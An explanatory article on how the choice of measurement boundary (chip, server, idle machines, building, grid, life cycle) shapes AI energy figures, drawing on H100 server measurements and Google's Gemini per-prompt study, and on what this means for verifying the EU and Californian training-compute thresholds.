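# System boundaries in AI energy reporting and their consequences for compute governance

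## What an AI energy figure counts

The energy use of artificial intelligence (AI) is the electricity that computers and the buildings around them consume in making AI models and running them for users. Companies, researchers and governments publish figures for anything from a single chatbot answer to all the data centres in a country. Two correctly measured figures can differ widely because they count different things. One may cover only the chips that do the arithmetic, while another also includes the building's cooling, spare machines kept ready for customers, or emissions from making the chips. The list of energy uses or emissions that a figure includes is its boundary (some authors write "system boundary" or "measurement boundary").

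The choice of boundary matters most obviously to people who study the environmental impact of computing, and it now matters to AI law too. Several jurisdictions decide which AI models deserve scrutiny by the amount of computation that went into them, and this computation uses electricity. Anyone who knows one quantity can try to estimate the other, but they need to know what the first one covers.

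### Power, energy and the machines

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Electricity meters record the total energy used over a period in watt-hours. One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 2,000-watt kettle running for three minutes uses 100 watt-hours, the same as a 10-watt lamp running for ten hours.

People in the industry usually describe a data centre by the maximum power it can draw. A 100-megawatt site drawing full power all year would use 876 gigawatt-hours of energy. In practice, the draw rises and falls, so the real total would be lower. Converting megawatts into an energy total requires knowing how long and how hard the machines ran.

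Most AI computation runs on chips called accelerators. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from the American company NVIDIA. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A server is a complete computer built to sit in a rack. An AI server typically holds several accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards, which are together called the host. A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of servers, with the cooling and electrical equipment that keeps them running.

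These machines do two different jobs, training and inference. Training creates a model, which consists largely of a very large set of numbers called parameters. A computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions improve. Developers generally begin with a long run on very broad data, called pre-training, and then refine the result, for example by fine-tuning it on narrower data. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when somebody types a question and the model computes an answer.

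*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, contrasts how training and inference use hardware. Training does a large amount of computation in a limited period, usually on one supercomputer. Inference runs on many copies of the model, which can be on separate machines. A single answer needs far less computation than the training run did, but a popular service may have hundreds of millions of users, and the article says that cumulative computation for inference could exceed that for training by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A phrase like "the energy used by a model" is therefore close to useless by itself. A training run has a total because it ends, but inference continues for as long as people use the service, so its energy can be totalled only for a stated period or number of answers.

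### Boundary and functional unit

The functional unit of an energy figure is what the figure is "per". For AI, this might be one chatbot answer, one training run or one agent task, meaning a job that a model works through in many steps by itself. The functional unit is easy to confuse with the boundary.

Suppose a woman drives twenty kilometres to work and wants to know what the drive costs her. The petrol costs £3, and adding a share of the insurance, the repairs and the price of the car brings the total to £8. Per kilometre, those sums are 15p and 40p. All four figures correctly describe the same drive. She sets the boundary when she decides which costs to include, and the functional unit when she decides whether to count per trip or per kilometre. She can make each choice independently of the other.

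AI energy figures vary in both their functional unit, such as an answer or a task, and their boundary. An agent task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, so a figure per task can be much larger than a figure per answer, even with the same boundary. Google's 2025 figures of 0.10 and 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant have the same functional unit but different boundaries.

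Energy figures also differ for reasons other than accounting. A long answer takes more computation than a short one. A newer chip generally does more work per watt-hour, and a busy server spreads the electricity it would use anyway over more customers. If one company's figure is half another's, a reader has to rule out differences in the boundary and the functional unit before asking whether the task, the hardware or the level of use explains the gap. Published figures often include too little detail to make these checks.

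Six layers come up again and again in AI energy figures. From the inside outwards:

1. Accelerator: the electricity that the AI chips themselves draw while they work on the task.
2. Host: the processors, memory, fans and other parts of the server around those chips.
3. Idle capacity: machines that an operator keeps powered and ready for the service, but that have no work at that moment.
4. Facility: cooling, and the power that the building's electrical equipment loses on the way to the servers, which operators usually express through a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE).
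5. Grid: the emissions from generating the electricity that the facility uses.
6. Life cycle: the manufacture of the hardware and the buildings, and the experiments and failed runs behind a finished model.

The layers do not nest perfectly. Each of the first four adds watt-hours to the ones before it. The grid layer converts watt-hours into grams or tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the result depends on the source of the electricity as well as the amount. The life-cycle layer mixes the two units, because a failed training run uses electricity, while the burden of making a chip usually appears as emissions. Studies also do not have to add the layers in order. A study can include chip manufacturing but leave out idle machines, in which case calling it "comprehensive" would mean very little.

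### Compute, and why laws count it

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, on numbers that may have a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an accelerator with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

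*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car travels. In this analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed and electricity is its fuel. FLOP/s and watts are both rates, and FLOP and watt-hours are their totals over time.

Compute governance means regulating AI through chips and computation. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost and with little trace, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which somebody has to buy, house and power. Governments can act on the hardware, for instance by restricting exports of advanced chips. They can also set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which legal duties apply to a model or a computing cluster. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set one threshold in FLOP for training a model and another in operations per second for the capacity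 of a computing cluster, regardless of its use.

Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, to identify models that may need regulation. Regulators need to identify these models before release, and ideally before training ends. Capabilities can't be tested directly until there is a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until people start using it. Compute can be estimated earlier because developers have to budget for it in advance. It also tracks capability to some extent. Scaling laws relate the compute used to train a model to the size of its prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. Developers can't easily evade a compute threshold, since training with less compute generally produces a weaker model, and outsiders such as the company that rents out the chips can check how much was used.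 Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms.

All this supports a modest use of thresholds. Heim and Koessler want them as an "initial filter" that brings a model to a regulator's attention, after which tests of the model itself should determine what precautions it needs. They were arguing partly against the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who in 2024 questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. They accept much of her criticism, including that some high-compute models pose little danger, that some low-compute models may pose a lot, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

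*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that improvements in algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match a given model three years later with a sixteenth of the computation, and a fixed threshold would miss the new model. This seems to be a reason to lower thresholds over time, while the falling price of computation is a reason to raise them, because it lets smaller and smaller developers exceed any fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler do not think it is obvious which way thresholds should move.

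### The two lines in force

The main legal thresholds for training compute are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in the United States. About a thousand A100s running at peak speed for a year would reach the lower threshold, and ten thousand would reach the higher one, though no real training run sustains peak speed. Both thresholds still apply as of December 2026, although the American one has moved from federal to state law.

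Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is therefore classified as having systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it judges the capabilities or impact equivalent, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The 2026 amending regulation postponed or simplified other parts of the Act but did not amend Article 51, so it left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

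In the United States, the threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on taking office. California then adopted the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as KPMG notes. AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also, among other duties, publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

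*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* reports the same 10^26 threshold in the New York law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports it in the Illinois law. The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has not set a federal threshold to replace the one in the old executive order. The FRONTIER Act, one candidate for a federal AI law, was still a proposal on 20 November, when *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) covered a new draft.

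Because the American thresholds are ten times the European one, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the European presumption but outside the American definitions. Whether a model exceeds a threshold can also depend on what its developer includes within the boundary of the compute figure, since the European and Californian rules both count fine-tuning as well as the initial training run.

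### Two figures for one activity

Regulators increasingly hold both energy and compute figures for the same activity. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Separate European rules require operators of larger data centres to report their electricity use. Regulators may want to check one kind of figure against the other. California has a particular reason to do so, because an electricity meter is one of the few instruments an outsider could read, and AGORA's text of SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to aim for definitions of a frontier model that parties other than the developer can verify. The department must review the definition every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027.

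The check works only if the person making it knows the boundary of each figure. NVIDIA rates the server version of the A100 at 400 watts, so a week at full draw uses about 67 kilowatt-hours, and at peak speed each kilowatt-hour corresponds to about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Suppose the building's meter attributes 100 kilowatt-hours (an invented figure) to the same week, because the rest of the server and the cooling also draw power. An inspector who mistakes this for the chip's electricity alone will overestimate the chip's computation by about half. On a large training run, the same error would make 7 × 10^24 FLOP look like slightly more than 10^25, and the developer would seem to have crossed the European threshold without reporting it. The opposite error, treating a chip-only figure as though it covered the whole building, would make a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP appear to fall below the threshold.

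## From the chip to the server

The smallest boundary in common use contains only the accelerators. The next adds the host and so covers the whole server. An engineer can get an energy figure at this level by reading the power sensors built into the chips, metering the server's electricity supply, or multiplying the manufacturer's rated power by the hours the chips ran. The results for one job can differ by more than a factor of two.

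### Sensors on the chip

Nearly all recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a power sensor. The current feeding the board passes through a small resistor, a monitoring chip measures the voltage across it, and the driver software converts this to watts. Users can read the result through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on NVML. To calculate energy, a program multiplies each reading by the time since the previous one and adds up the products.

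The sensor covers the GPU board, including its memory, but not the host, and its readings are imperfect even for the board. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested over 70 NVIDIA GPUs with a program that switched between high and low power in a controlled rhythm. They checked the cards they could physically reach against an external meter that took 5,000 samples a second. At a steady load, most cards read within about 5% of the meter. On a 700-watt chip, a 5% error is 35 watts, seven times the 5-watt margin stated in NVIDIA's documentation. Each card's error was nearly proportional to its power, so a programmer can trust the sensor to show which of two versions of a program draws more power on the same card, but comparisons between cards are less reliable.

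Timing causes larger errors. On the A100, the reading updates every 100 milliseconds but averages only the last 25, so the sensor ignores three quarters of the run. The H100 has the same gap in its "instant" mode, although its default reading averages over a full second. If a program's power draw rises and falls in step with the updates, the sensor can record mostly highs or mostly lows. Yang and colleagues ran nine realistic programs once each, and the energy figures from the uncorrected readings were wrong by 39% on average. Repeating the programs, varying the start times and correcting for the sensor's lag cut the average error to 5%. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external meter for this kind of work, researchers have had to lengthen short GPU programs by several orders of magnitude to collect enough readings.

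These gaps should matter much less for a training run that lasts weeks, because the missed highs and lows will mostly average out. The 5% error on each chip remains, though these errors may also partly cancel across thousands of chips if some readings are too high and others too low.

A change of hardware can also change the boundary. NVIDIA's GH200 puts a GPU and a CPU in one package. Yang and colleagues found that its "instant" reading includes the CPU and presumably the CPU's memory, while its "average" reading covers only the GPU. The same measurement script could therefore cover more hardware on a GH200 than on an H100.

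### Software trackers

CodeCarbon, a free Python package, is one of the most widely used tools for reporting the energy of AI experiments. It takes GPU power from NVML and processor power from counters that Intel builds into its chips, then adds an estimate for memory. Its boundary is wider than the GPU but narrower than the server, because it has no readings for fans, network cards or losses in the power supply. Zeus, a research tool for measuring and reducing the energy of GPU training, also gets its GPU readings from NVML.

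CodeCarbon users can also change the boundary in the settings. In "machine" mode, the tool estimates the energy consumption of the whole computer, and in "process" mode only the part due to one program. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), which compares AI agents for software developers, uses "process" mode. Its figures would not be directly comparable with "machine" figures for the same agents, even though both come from CodeCarbon.

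Several researchers have checked CodeCarbon against a physical meter. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation with one gaming GPU. He plugged the workstation into a cheap household energy meter and recorded the display with a camera. CodeCarbon's estimates rose and fell with the metered figures but were consistently 20 to 30% too low. In *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?*, Bouza, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023) compared several trackers on research servers. CodeCarbon reported 96% of the metered energy in one experiment and 80% in another, while CarbonTracker reported 66% and 64%.

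An energy estimate can also be close partly by luck, when its errors offset each other. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) attached a calibrated meter to a server with four H100s and trained image models on it. CodeCarbon's estimate was about 10% off. The version they tested assumed 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory, or 750 watts on this server, but they put the memory's real draw at 12 watts. The parts of the server that CodeCarbon could not read drew roughly 800 watts, and up to 941 watts in a stress test. The overestimate for memory made up for most of this missing power. With less memory installed, the same formula would have produced a larger error.

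Kocher and colleagues suggest measuring the unread part of a server once, both idle and under load, and using that measurement instead of the memory estimate. On their machine, calibrating with a simple computing load reduced the largest error to 6.6%. The same correction would not suit every server, because the unread part depends on the fans, the power supplies and the amount of other equipment inside.

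The way a program collects the readings also affects their accuracy. In an earlier experiment, Kocher and colleagues measured GPU power by calling nvidia-smi ten times a second. In 39% of the training passes, which lasted about 12 seconds on average, they got ten readings or fewer instead of the expected hundred or more. Energy figures for single passes correlated poorly with the meter (0.64). When they called NVML directly, the correlation rose to 0.99.

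### Meters on the power supply

A meter between the socket and the server measures the power used by everything inside the case, including parts without their own sensors. The server's fans therefore count as IT load, the power drawn by computing equipment rather than by the building. The meter leaves out network switches and storage in other cabinets, as well as the building's cooling. Its reading also cannot be broken down by component, or by customer when two share the machine.

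Laboratory meters are accurate to a fraction of a percent, but a data centre can't put one on every server. Operators instead rely on meters in the power strips of each rack (the cabinet that holds the servers) or in the power supplies, and these also have errors. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a Meta data centre with about 83,000 GPUs, where the power supplies consistently reported more power than the racks were using. Meta's engineers found this by comparing the power supplies' readings with those from an oscilloscope on one rack and from sensors on the electrical panels that feed several racks. They now take the 70th percentile of the power supplies' readings for each minute, which matches the panel sensors better than the maximum does.

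The main problem with meters for outsiders is that only the operator can read them and that the readings are usually impossible to retrieve months or years after a training run.

### Rated power multiplied by hours

Without a sensor or a meter, an analyst can still calculate

energy = rated power × number of chips × hours.

Multiplying a training run's total chip-hours by the chip's rated power gives an estimate of the run's energy use. Developers often publish the chip-hours, and manufacturers publish the ratings, so anyone can make this estimate years later. The method is common in research, and Meta used it to estimate the carbon footprint of its Llama models, as Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) note in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*.

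An energy estimate can use either the chip's power rating or the server's. The chip's rating leaves out the host, and using it assumes that the chip runs at full power throughout. The server's rating includes the host, but it is a safety limit for electricians that allows for every component drawing its maximum at once.

A chip's power rating alone gives little idea of how much power it will draw on a particular job. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran image models on NVIDIA's newer B200 and B300 chips and measured power with the on-board sensors. One large model pushed both chips to at least 95% of their ratings. Another left the B300 at 36%, apparently because the chip was repeatedly idle between many small operations. In that case, rated power would overstate the chip's energy use almost threefold.

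Fischer also tested this method on his workstation and found that its estimates ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. Small models used less than the fixed figure, and large ones used more. Part of the underestimate arose because he took 300 watts for the GPU from a popular online calculator, while NVIDIA rates that card, the RTX 4090, at 450 watts. The largest draw he measured for the whole workstation was 534 watts.

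### What an H100 server draws

The best public evidence on a data-centre server's power draw comes from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100 GPUs at the rack's power strips. NVIDIA rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts (kW). It drew 1.86 kW when idle and a median of 7.92 kW while training a 13-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2. A stress test that loaded the GPUs, processors and memory together peaked at 8.48 kW, 17% below the rating.

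Their other workload was ResNet, an image classifier, which they trained twice with different batch sizes (the number of images the computer processes before it adjusts the model). Raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 images increased the median power draw from 4.68 to 6.26 kW but shortened training from almost 27 hours to about five, so total energy use fell from 123 to 30 kilowatt-hours. The boundary and the hardware were the same both times, and the fourfold difference came entirely from how fully the job used the chips. A higher power draw therefore doesn't necessarily mean higher energy use.

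The Brookhaven data came from one server in one laboratory, but most large models train on many servers at once. Newkirk and colleagues therefore added results that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, had submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times computers on standard AI training jobs. The company's servers also held eight H100s each, but had different processors and more memory. For jobs on several servers, Newkirk and colleagues included each server's share of the network's power, which makes the boundary slightly wider. The combined data cover nine training runs on up to 64 servers.

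The table gives the average draw per server in each run. The last two columns give the error an analyst would make by using the combined rating of the eight chips (5.6 kW) or the rating of the server (10.2 kW).

| Training run | Servers | Average draw per server | Error with chip ratings | Error with server rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Brookhaven | 1 | 7.79 kW | −28% | +31% |
| Llama 70B, MLPerf | 8 | 7.73 kW | −28% | +32% |
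| GPT-3 175B, MLPerf | 64 | 7.67 kW | −27% | +33% |
| Llama 70B, MLPerf | 1 | 6.78 kW | −17% | +50% |
| ResNet, MLPerf | 1 | 6.76 kW | −17% | +51% |
| ResNet, MLPerf | 8 | 6.36 kW | −12% | +60% |
| Llama 70B, MLPerf | 64 | 5.91 kW | −5% | +73% |
| ResNet, large batch, Brookhaven | 1 | 5.76 kW | −3% | +77% |
| ResNet, small batch, Brookhaven | 1 | 4.60 kW | +22% | +122% |

The highest average, 7.79 kW, is 76% of the server's rating. The paper's finding that even heavy training draws no more than 76% of rated power comes from this figure, so it applies to averages over a whole run. Momentary draw was higher, with a peak in the data of 8.76 kW, or 86% of the rating. Some of the MLPerf runs were also very short. The 64-server Llama job took about two minutes, so starting up and finishing probably lowered its average.

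Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts a server's draw from the amount of computation it does:

average power = idle power + β × log(x) / (α + log(x)).

Here x is the number of FLOP each server performs in one training step. The constant α controls how quickly power rises with computation, and β is the most that computing can add to the idle draw. They set idle power at 1.86 kW and estimated β as 6.89 kW for transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots, and 6.28 kW for image classifiers like ResNet. As computation per step grows, power levels off towards 8.75 kW for transformers, close to the highest draw recorded in the nine runs.

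The formula's energy predictions were wrong by 11.4% on average, compared with 27% for the chip rating and 37% for the server rating. On four further runs not used for fitting, its error was 5.4%. The formula does better than the ratings on all the paper's figures, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because those figures differ. A simple average of the errors in the paper's table gives 18% for the chip rating and 59% for the server rating, while a chart in the same paper gives 22% and 42%.

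The formula has other limitations. Newkirk and colleagues left the small-batch ResNet run out of the final fit because its GPUs were busy only 36% of the time, so the formula describes well-tuned training. Only four extra runs tested the formula, and two of them trained the same Llama model that appears in the original data. The largest commercial clusters have tens of thousands of GPUs, and these data don't show whether their servers behave the same way.

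On a large cluster, the choice between measured and rated power greatly affects the energy estimate. Newkirk and colleagues consider a hypothetical run of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days. Their formula predicts 7.3 kW per server and, with an allowance for the building, a total of 49 gigawatt-hours. Using the server's rated power instead gives 68 gigawatt-hours.

### The ladder for one H100

Dividing the server figures by eight puts them on the same scale as the chip's rating.

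| Figure | Watts per H100 |
|---|---|
| Idle server, measured | 230 |
| Chip rating | 700 |
| Whole server in heavy training, measured | 970 |
| Whole server in a stress test, measured peak | 1,060 |
| Server rating | 1,275 |

A training run of 1,000 chip-hours would come to 700 kilowatt-hours by the chip rating, 1,275 by the server rating and about 970 by the meter. An analyst without a meter reading can estimate what the servers used in a heavy training run by multiplying the chip-based figure by about 1.4 or the server-based figure by about 0.76.

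The server drew 970 watts per GPU, and the chip's power limit is 700 watts. The rest of the server must therefore have drawn at least 270 watts per GPU, and more if the GPUs stayed below their limit. A chip-only figure for this job would have missed at least 28% of the server's electricity, even with a perfect sensor.

The chip-rating method leaves out the host, which makes its result too low, and assumes full power, which makes it too high. These errors almost cancelled in the large-batch ResNet run, where the server drew 720 watts per GPU and the chip rating of 700 watts was 3% too low. The same method was 28% too low for Llama 2 and 22% too high for the small-batch ResNet run. Someone who had checked it only against the large-batch run might have concluded that the host hardly mattered.

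Cancellation also means that correcting only one error can make an estimate worse. Suppose an analyst adds 270 watts per GPU to a chip-rating estimate to account for the host. This fixes the figure for Llama 2 but raises the error for the large-batch ResNet run from 3% to about 35%. To improve both estimates, the analyst would need to know how heavily the chips were used as well as what the boundary was.

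### Blackwell racks

The H100's successors in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation include the B200, B300 and GB200. Companies can still buy the B200 and B300 in eight-GPU servers, while the GB200 combines GPUs with NVIDIA's own CPUs and links the GPUs of a whole rack or more into one machine. The reasoning behind the ladder applies to all of them, but the numbers need replacing.

The most detailed public figures for the GB200 are the power budgets at Meta's data centre, where each rack holds 36 GPUs that can draw up to 1,200 watts each. Ardestani and colleagues give a budget of 56.2 kW for a rack at that limit, or 1,560 watts per GPU. Meta initially planned to limit each GPU to 960 watts, which reduced the rack budget to 49.6 kW, or 1,380 watts per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues' budget for the H100 works out at 1,110 watts per GPU, well above the 970 watts that Newkirk and colleagues measured in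 heavy training. A budget is the power that planners reserve, so the GB200 figures probably overstate average use as well.

Meta lowered the limit to fit more GPUs into the same electricity supply. Its simulations indicated that cutting the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce each GPU's performance by only about 5%. After installation, engineers tested a language model on a rack and settled on 1,020 watts, at which the rack's adjusted readings roughly matched the 49.6 kW budget. Per GPU, that budget is about 1.35 times the limit, close to the H100's ratio of 1.4. But an outsider who knew only the 1,200-watt rating would need a factor of 1.15. These readings are nearer to a sustained peak than to an average over a whole run, so both factors may be slightly high.

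Zand and colleagues measured B200 and B300 power only at the GPU. They read one GPU's sensor in each server and assumed that the other seven drew a similar amount, without metering the server itself. The measured GPUs drew 36 to 97% of their rated power, so multiplying any Blackwell rating by chip-hours is unreliable, but these measurements do not show the host's share of server power.

The rack design also changes which equipment falls inside the boundary. An H100 server cools itself largely with fans inside the case, so a meter on its supply includes them. In Meta's GB200 racks, liquid carries away most of the heat. The fans account for only about 0.3 kW of the rack's budget, but separate cooling cabinets beside the racks need power equal to about 3% of the servers' power. A rack meter includes the switches that connect the GPUs within a rack, budgeted at 9.4 kW, or 260 watts per GPU, but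 not the network between racks, which needs roughly another 150 watts per GPU.

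## Idle machines and the energy of one chatbot answer

A chatbot has to respond whenever somebody writes to it, so its operator keeps machines switched on even when they have no questions to answer. Anyone calculating the energy of a single answer has to decide whether to include the energy these idle machines use, and most published figures leave it out.

### Why machines stand idle

Chatbot operators hold some capacity in reserve because demand varies over the day and occasionally jumps, and because servers fail. If every machine were already full, a burst of questions would leave users waiting. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) treats this reserve as necessary to meet a promised response time rather than as waste.

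Operators can't use up the reserve just by changing how they handle their current requests. AI servers process requests in batches, so the chip reads the model's parameters from memory once and applies them to many users' answers, which spreads the energy of that read across the batch. Larger batches therefore reduce the energy per answer up to a point, beyond which they make users wait longer without saving chip time.

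An idle server still draws a lot of power. The H100 server at Brookhaven drew 1.86 kW when idle, almost a quarter of its median draw while training Llama 2. Keeping a model loaded can add to this. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) analysed 18 days of records from 14 H100s in a live service and ran experiments on four types of GPU. An idle GPU with a program attached drew 26 to 67 watts more than one without, because the driver held the chip's clock at full speed. The amount of memory the model occupied made no measurable difference. Changing one driver setting removed nearly all of the extra power, and Vadari measured no added delay on the H100 or A100. Some idle energy therefore depends on configuration, so two operators with the same reserve could report different amounts.

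A group at Microsoft has estimated what idle capacity adds to a large service. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, assume that the load swings between 50% and 100% of capacity over the day and averages 75%. Their server draws 11.3 kW at full load and 2.7 kW when idle. Because the idle draw continues through the quiet hours, each request takes 8% more energy than it would on servers that were always full. They add 10% for spare machines and 10% for network equipment, which gives a combined factor of

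1.08 × 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.31.

The 8% depends on the idle draw, and would fall to between 5 and 6% with Brookhaven's 1.86 kW in place of 2.7 kW. All three allowances are assumptions or come from reference designs, whereas Google has measured the idle energy of a working service.

### How Google measured a prompt

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported that the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. They listed every model behind the assistant, including the supporting models that rank answers or route prompts. They then matched these models to the machines that ran them and collected readings from the machines' power supplies, recording the accelerators and the host separately. They also tracked how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much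 of that time it spent idle.

The calculation starts from the whole and works inwards. For each machine and hour,

total energy = machine power × assigned time × PUE

overhead = machine power × assigned time × (PUE − 1)

idle energy = idle power × idle time

active energy = total energy − overhead − idle energy.

PUE is the ratio of a building's total energy to the energy of its computing equipment, so PUE − 1 is the energy used for cooling and lost in electrical equipment, as a fraction of the computing equipment's energy. Elsworth and colleagues add up the results for all machines and split the active energy between accelerators and host in proportion to their average power. They then divide each part by the number of prompts over a day or longer.

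Suppose a company assigns one machine to a model for 24 hours. The machine draws 5 kW on average, six of the hours are idle at 2 kW, and the building's PUE is 1.1. The total is 132 kilowatt-hours, of which 12 are overhead and 12 are idle energy. That leaves 108 for active work. If the accelerators draw 70% of the machine's power, they account for 75.6 kilowatt-hours and the host for 32.4. With half a million prompts that day, the full figure comes to 0.26 Wh per prompt and the accelerator part to 0.15. (All these numbers are invented.)

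Google's accounting treats a machine as either idle or active at any moment. While it is active, all its power counts as active energy, including the baseline it would draw when idle. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* cites measurements in which a fixed baseline made up about half of a typical request's GPU energy, and 79% when the load was low and the answers were short. Google's idle share of 10% therefore excludes the baseline energy of active machines, and less than 90% of the total went into computing answers.

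Elsworth and colleagues leave out several things:

- the networks that carry prompts to and from Google, and users' own phones and computers, because Google does not control how they operate
- the network inside the data centre, which they estimate to be negligible for a text prompt
- data storage and the training of the models.

The internal network is the most debatable of these omissions. Google does count communication between accelerators in the same machine, but David Mytton, who writes about sustainable computing, points out that it gave no number to support "negligible" (*The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*). Oviedo and colleagues allow 10% for network equipment, based on an NVIDIA reference design in which switches take about 8% of peak computing power. That design is for large clusters whose GPUs exchange data constantly, so the right allowance for a text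 chatbot could be smaller.

### From 0.10 to 0.24 watt-hours

Elsworth and colleagues also published a much lower figure for the median prompt, 0.10 Wh, which they meant to resemble earlier benchmarks. Vahdat and Dean (2025) announced the study in a post, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, where they describe the lower figure as the result of counting only active TPUs and GPUs and call it "an optimistic scenario at best". A reader of the post would conclude that the wider boundary multiplied the figure by 2.4.

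However, the two figures also come from different sets of data centres. The higher one is an average over Google's fleet, while the lower one covers only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues break down the energy use for both sets, so readers can separate the two effects.

| Part, in Wh per median prompt | Whole fleet | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
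| Accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Building overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum of the parts | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Counting all energy use instead of only the accelerators' multiplies the fleet figure by about 1.7, or by 1.72 according to Elsworth and colleagues, who used unrounded shares. The same change also multiplies the figure for the most efficient tenth by 1.7. Moving from the most efficient tenth to the whole fleet, with the boundary held fixed, multiplies the figure by 1.4. The product of the two factors, 1.4 × 1.72, is the 2.4-fold gap. Of the 0.14 watt-hour difference, 0.04 comes from the choice of data centres and 0.10 from the boundary.

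The published values have only two decimal places, so the factor of 1.4 could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.5. Elsworth and colleagues use the efficient data centres as a stand-in for the busy machines in a benchmark. But choosing sites by energy per prompt would also favour those with newer chips or those that received shorter prompts, so busier machines may not account for the whole factor.

The host is the largest addition, at 0.06 Wh on top of the accelerators' 0.14 Wh. Together they use about 1.4 times as much energy as the accelerators alone, which is close to the ratio of a working H100 server's power draw to its chips' rated power. Idle machines and the building add only about 0.02 Wh each. Google says it moves models between machines in near real time as demand changes, and its buildings are unusually efficient, with an average PUE of 1.09. A smaller company with uneven demand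 could easily have a larger share of its energy go to idle machines and the building.

### The choice of a median

Google's median of 0.24 Wh is the average energy per prompt for one model, not the middle value of a list of individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculate this average for each model, rank the models from lowest to highest, and count prompts up the ranking until they have covered half of all prompts. They publish the average for the model they reach. Long prompts to that model therefore raise the figure, while prompts to higher-ranked models affect only the position of the halfway point, however much energy they use.

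Google chose a median because the distribution is skewed. A small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, either because the text is long or because the model serving them runs on underused machines. These outliers vary a lot over time, so a mean would be unstable and of little use to the typical user, who was the intended audience. In the MIT Technology Review article *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy an AI prompt uses*, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said that people "shouldn't have major concerns" about the energy or water their prompts use. Sasha Luccioni, an AI and climate researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, welcomed the publication in the same article.

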